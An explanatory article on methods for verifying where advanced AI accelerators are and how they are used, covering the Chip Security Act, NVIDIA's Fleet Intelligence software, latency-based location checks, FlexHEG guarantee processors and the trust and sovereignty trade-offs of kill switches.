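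As of early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

NVIDIA had changed its position three days earlier, on 30 November 2026, when it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software, which NVIDIA had introduced as optional in December 2025, lets customers monitor their accelerators and can estimate where the accelerators are.

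#### Measuring distance by delay

The best-developed technical method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with its identity key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark is therefore at most:

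d = 100 × t kilometres

The limit is about 150 × t if part of the route uses radio, which is faster than fibre. Suppose a company has a licence to use its chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is nearby in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds places the chip within 400 km of the landmark, or within 600 km if part of the route uses radio. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, even with radio.

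A slow reply is less informative. If traffic in Johor delays the reply to 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, including Shenzhen. An operator can add delay on purpose, but this only makes the result inconclusive. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines can make a distant chip seem closer. This works if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, but no cable can carry a signal faster than the physical limit. Placing landmarks close to the licensed sites makes the test much more precise.

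*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a stolen identity key defeats the method. A smuggler who extracts the key from an accelerator can put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which then answers every challenge while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 accelerators would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times.

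Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. This is cheap for a large chipmaker, but the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips during shipping. A diverted chip would show up as one that never reported, and someone would then have to investigate.

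#### Who is using the chip

A chip in Johor can pass every location check while engineers in Shanghai use it over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this kind of remote access. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

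Company records can help identify a customer's owners, but a shell company can hide who they are. A cloud operator may also split a large job among several accounts. An outside government then has to trust the operator's records or find evidence of how the chips are used.

### Chips that prove how their owners use them

Hardware could supply some of this evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which places a small "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator or group of accelerators, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor would read the data and instructions going in and out, and sign statements about them. FlexHEG extends confidential computing, which can already produce a signed record of the software a machine loaded.

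During training, each guarantee processor could count the operations behind its results and attach a signed receipt to them. The processors could then combine their receipts into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without disclosing the exact number or the model's design.

The same receipts could support a claim that a computation did not happen. For example, a data centre with 1,000 accelerators, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. If receipts for weather simulations and recorded idle time account for 2.5 × 10^24, no more than about 10^23 remain for a secret training run. This argument also depends on a reliable list of chips, because the operator could have undeclared accelerators elsewhere.

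A chip's end use is harder to prove than its location or the code it runs. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so a processor cannot distinguish the two uses. A chip can show that a model ran with certain safeguards, but not what someone later did with its answers.

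A cheaper method is to check a sample of the work instead of monitoring all of it. Ruiloba Portilla describes how an operator could log every job and a separate trusted machine could repeat a random selection. If 1 per cent of the log entries are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent. Sampling is therefore suited to finding a large hidden training run, but not a single forbidden query.

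Almost no standards exist for this kind of proof. In a survey of 84 hardware security standards, Ruiloba Portilla found only 12 that apply to GPUs and one on protecting software while it runs. None defined how to sample and repeat AI work. The counts are approximate because AI tools collected and rated the standards, with a human check, but the shortage of GPU standards is too large for the method to explain.

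An accelerator's casing is another weak point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical protection. All four are security products much smaller than an accelerator, and the paper says it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An accelerator's casing would also have to let out far more heat than theirs do.

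### What the owner could lose

NVIDIA argues in its post that a built-in control helps hackers, because anyone who learns to operate it gains the same power as its intended user. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 NSA encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, because a stolen shutdown key could stop a country's accelerators at once, while a stolen firmware key lets a thief attack only the machines they can reach.

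It is weaker against a location check, which mostly uses an identity key that the chip already has. The check still adds some risk because it needs new firmware that answers outside messages, and an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the check's results. But a false location would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than disable a data centre.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that in some versions of FlexHEG, guarantee processors could block the accelerator unless it receives a signed update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but it would also let whoever signs the updates disable every chip by withholding them, without sending a shutdown command.

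Chip owners worry about losing control of their hardware even when no hacker is involved. In one post, NVIDIA compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It argued that monitoring software is different because it is optional and controlled by the user. But Fleet Intelligence has not been optional for neoclouds abroad since November 2026. Customers know about the software and its stated purpose is monitoring, so it is not a secret kill switch. However, customers who cannot get comparable chips elsewhere have little choice about accepting it.

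The effect on sales is uncertain. The H20 dispute supports NVIDIA's warning that such controls would damage trust in American technology. But NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so fewer sales are now at risk there. Sales of less advanced chips to the region still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. The larger risk is that buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe start looking for other suppliers.

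Verification could also increase sales. Ruiloba Portilla argues that foreign customers will use American cloud services more readily if they can check that nobody reads their data, and that importers could use the same technology to show that they comply with export rules. Cloud customers benefit from receiving proof that their data is private, but for importers, having their chips send proof to Washington is mainly a burden, unless they could not buy the chips otherwise.

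Even if nobody can switch a chip off, its location and activity records reduce privacy by showing where a company or a military has its computing power and when it is in use. In the original FlexHEG concept, the chip would enforce the rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. But Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would then need a register of owners and sites, which would itself be worth stealing.

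### Can both sides trust the same mechanism?

The more an outsider can learn or control, the more the owner has to accept.

| Mechanism | What the outsider gains | What the owner has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A count of the chips on one day | Visitors in the building |
| Replies to landmarks | A maximum distance from a known place | Disclosure of the rough location and of whether the chip is running |
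| The seller's monitoring software | Regular information about location and condition | The seller's code on the owner's machines |
| Guarantee processor that only proves claims | Evidence of selected facts about use | A component that can see the accelerator's data |
| Guarantee processor that enforces rules | The ability to block some uses | Somebody else's power to stop the chip |

A government that imports accelerators worries both that such a mechanism may have undisclosed functions and that the disclosed ones may work against the importer's interests. Openness helps only with the first worry.

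For those, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, letting experts from rival states question every choice, and taking some chips apart to compare them with the plans. This is realistic only because the guarantee processor can be small. At a speed that would take 30 years to image a whole accelerator, one microscope could photograph a block the size of Caliptra in three or four days. A guarantee processor would probably be larger than Caliptra, but still a small part of the accelerator. Inspectors could still miss a swap between cells that look identical, unless the designers had avoided using such cells.

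*Technical Options* also suggests running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer. If one came from the United States, one from China and one from a third country, no single maker could forge a result. But voting does not keep data secret, because one compromised processor could leak the data it handles. *Technical Options* warns that a compromised processor might also be able to sabotage the accelerator.

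Even with a trusted guarantee processor, the accelerator beside it remains unexamined. Sending all the accelerator's traffic through the guarantee processor would make it harder for a hidden function in the accelerator to contact its creator, but it wouldn't stop one that returns wrong answers when a certain pattern appears in ordinary data.

The risk a kill switch poses to the country it could be used against depends on who holds the keys, not on whether the switch has been publicly announced. Petrie and colleagues propose that several major states would have to sign each change of rules, and ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a presentation of the same idea to an international audience. Joint control would stop Washington or Beijing from acting alone, but a smaller country without a vote would depend on several foreign governments instead of one. Petrie and colleagues accept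 that states may see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

A chip that proves claims but enforces nothing would have the best chance of satisfying both its owner and an outsider who wants to verify those claims. The owner would decide when to send a proof, could see what it disclosed, and could refuse without losing the use of the chip. The outsider would lose the power to stop a smuggled accelerator, but would still notice if a registered one stopped sending proofs, and could demand an inspection or refuse further sales. Both sides would have to accept the same evidence, so the seller could not keep the design or the only set of verification keys to itself.

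Such a design is still years away, but there is already pressure to track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing a FlexHEG device that attests location would take one to two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Petrie and colleagues expected some of the demand for the technology to come from US export rules issued in January 2025, but the Commerce Department formally rescinded the rules in November 2026 without ever enforcing them. The Chip Security Act calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, which favours landmark checks and the maker's own software. Foreign owners would have to accept these methods without having helped to design or verify them.
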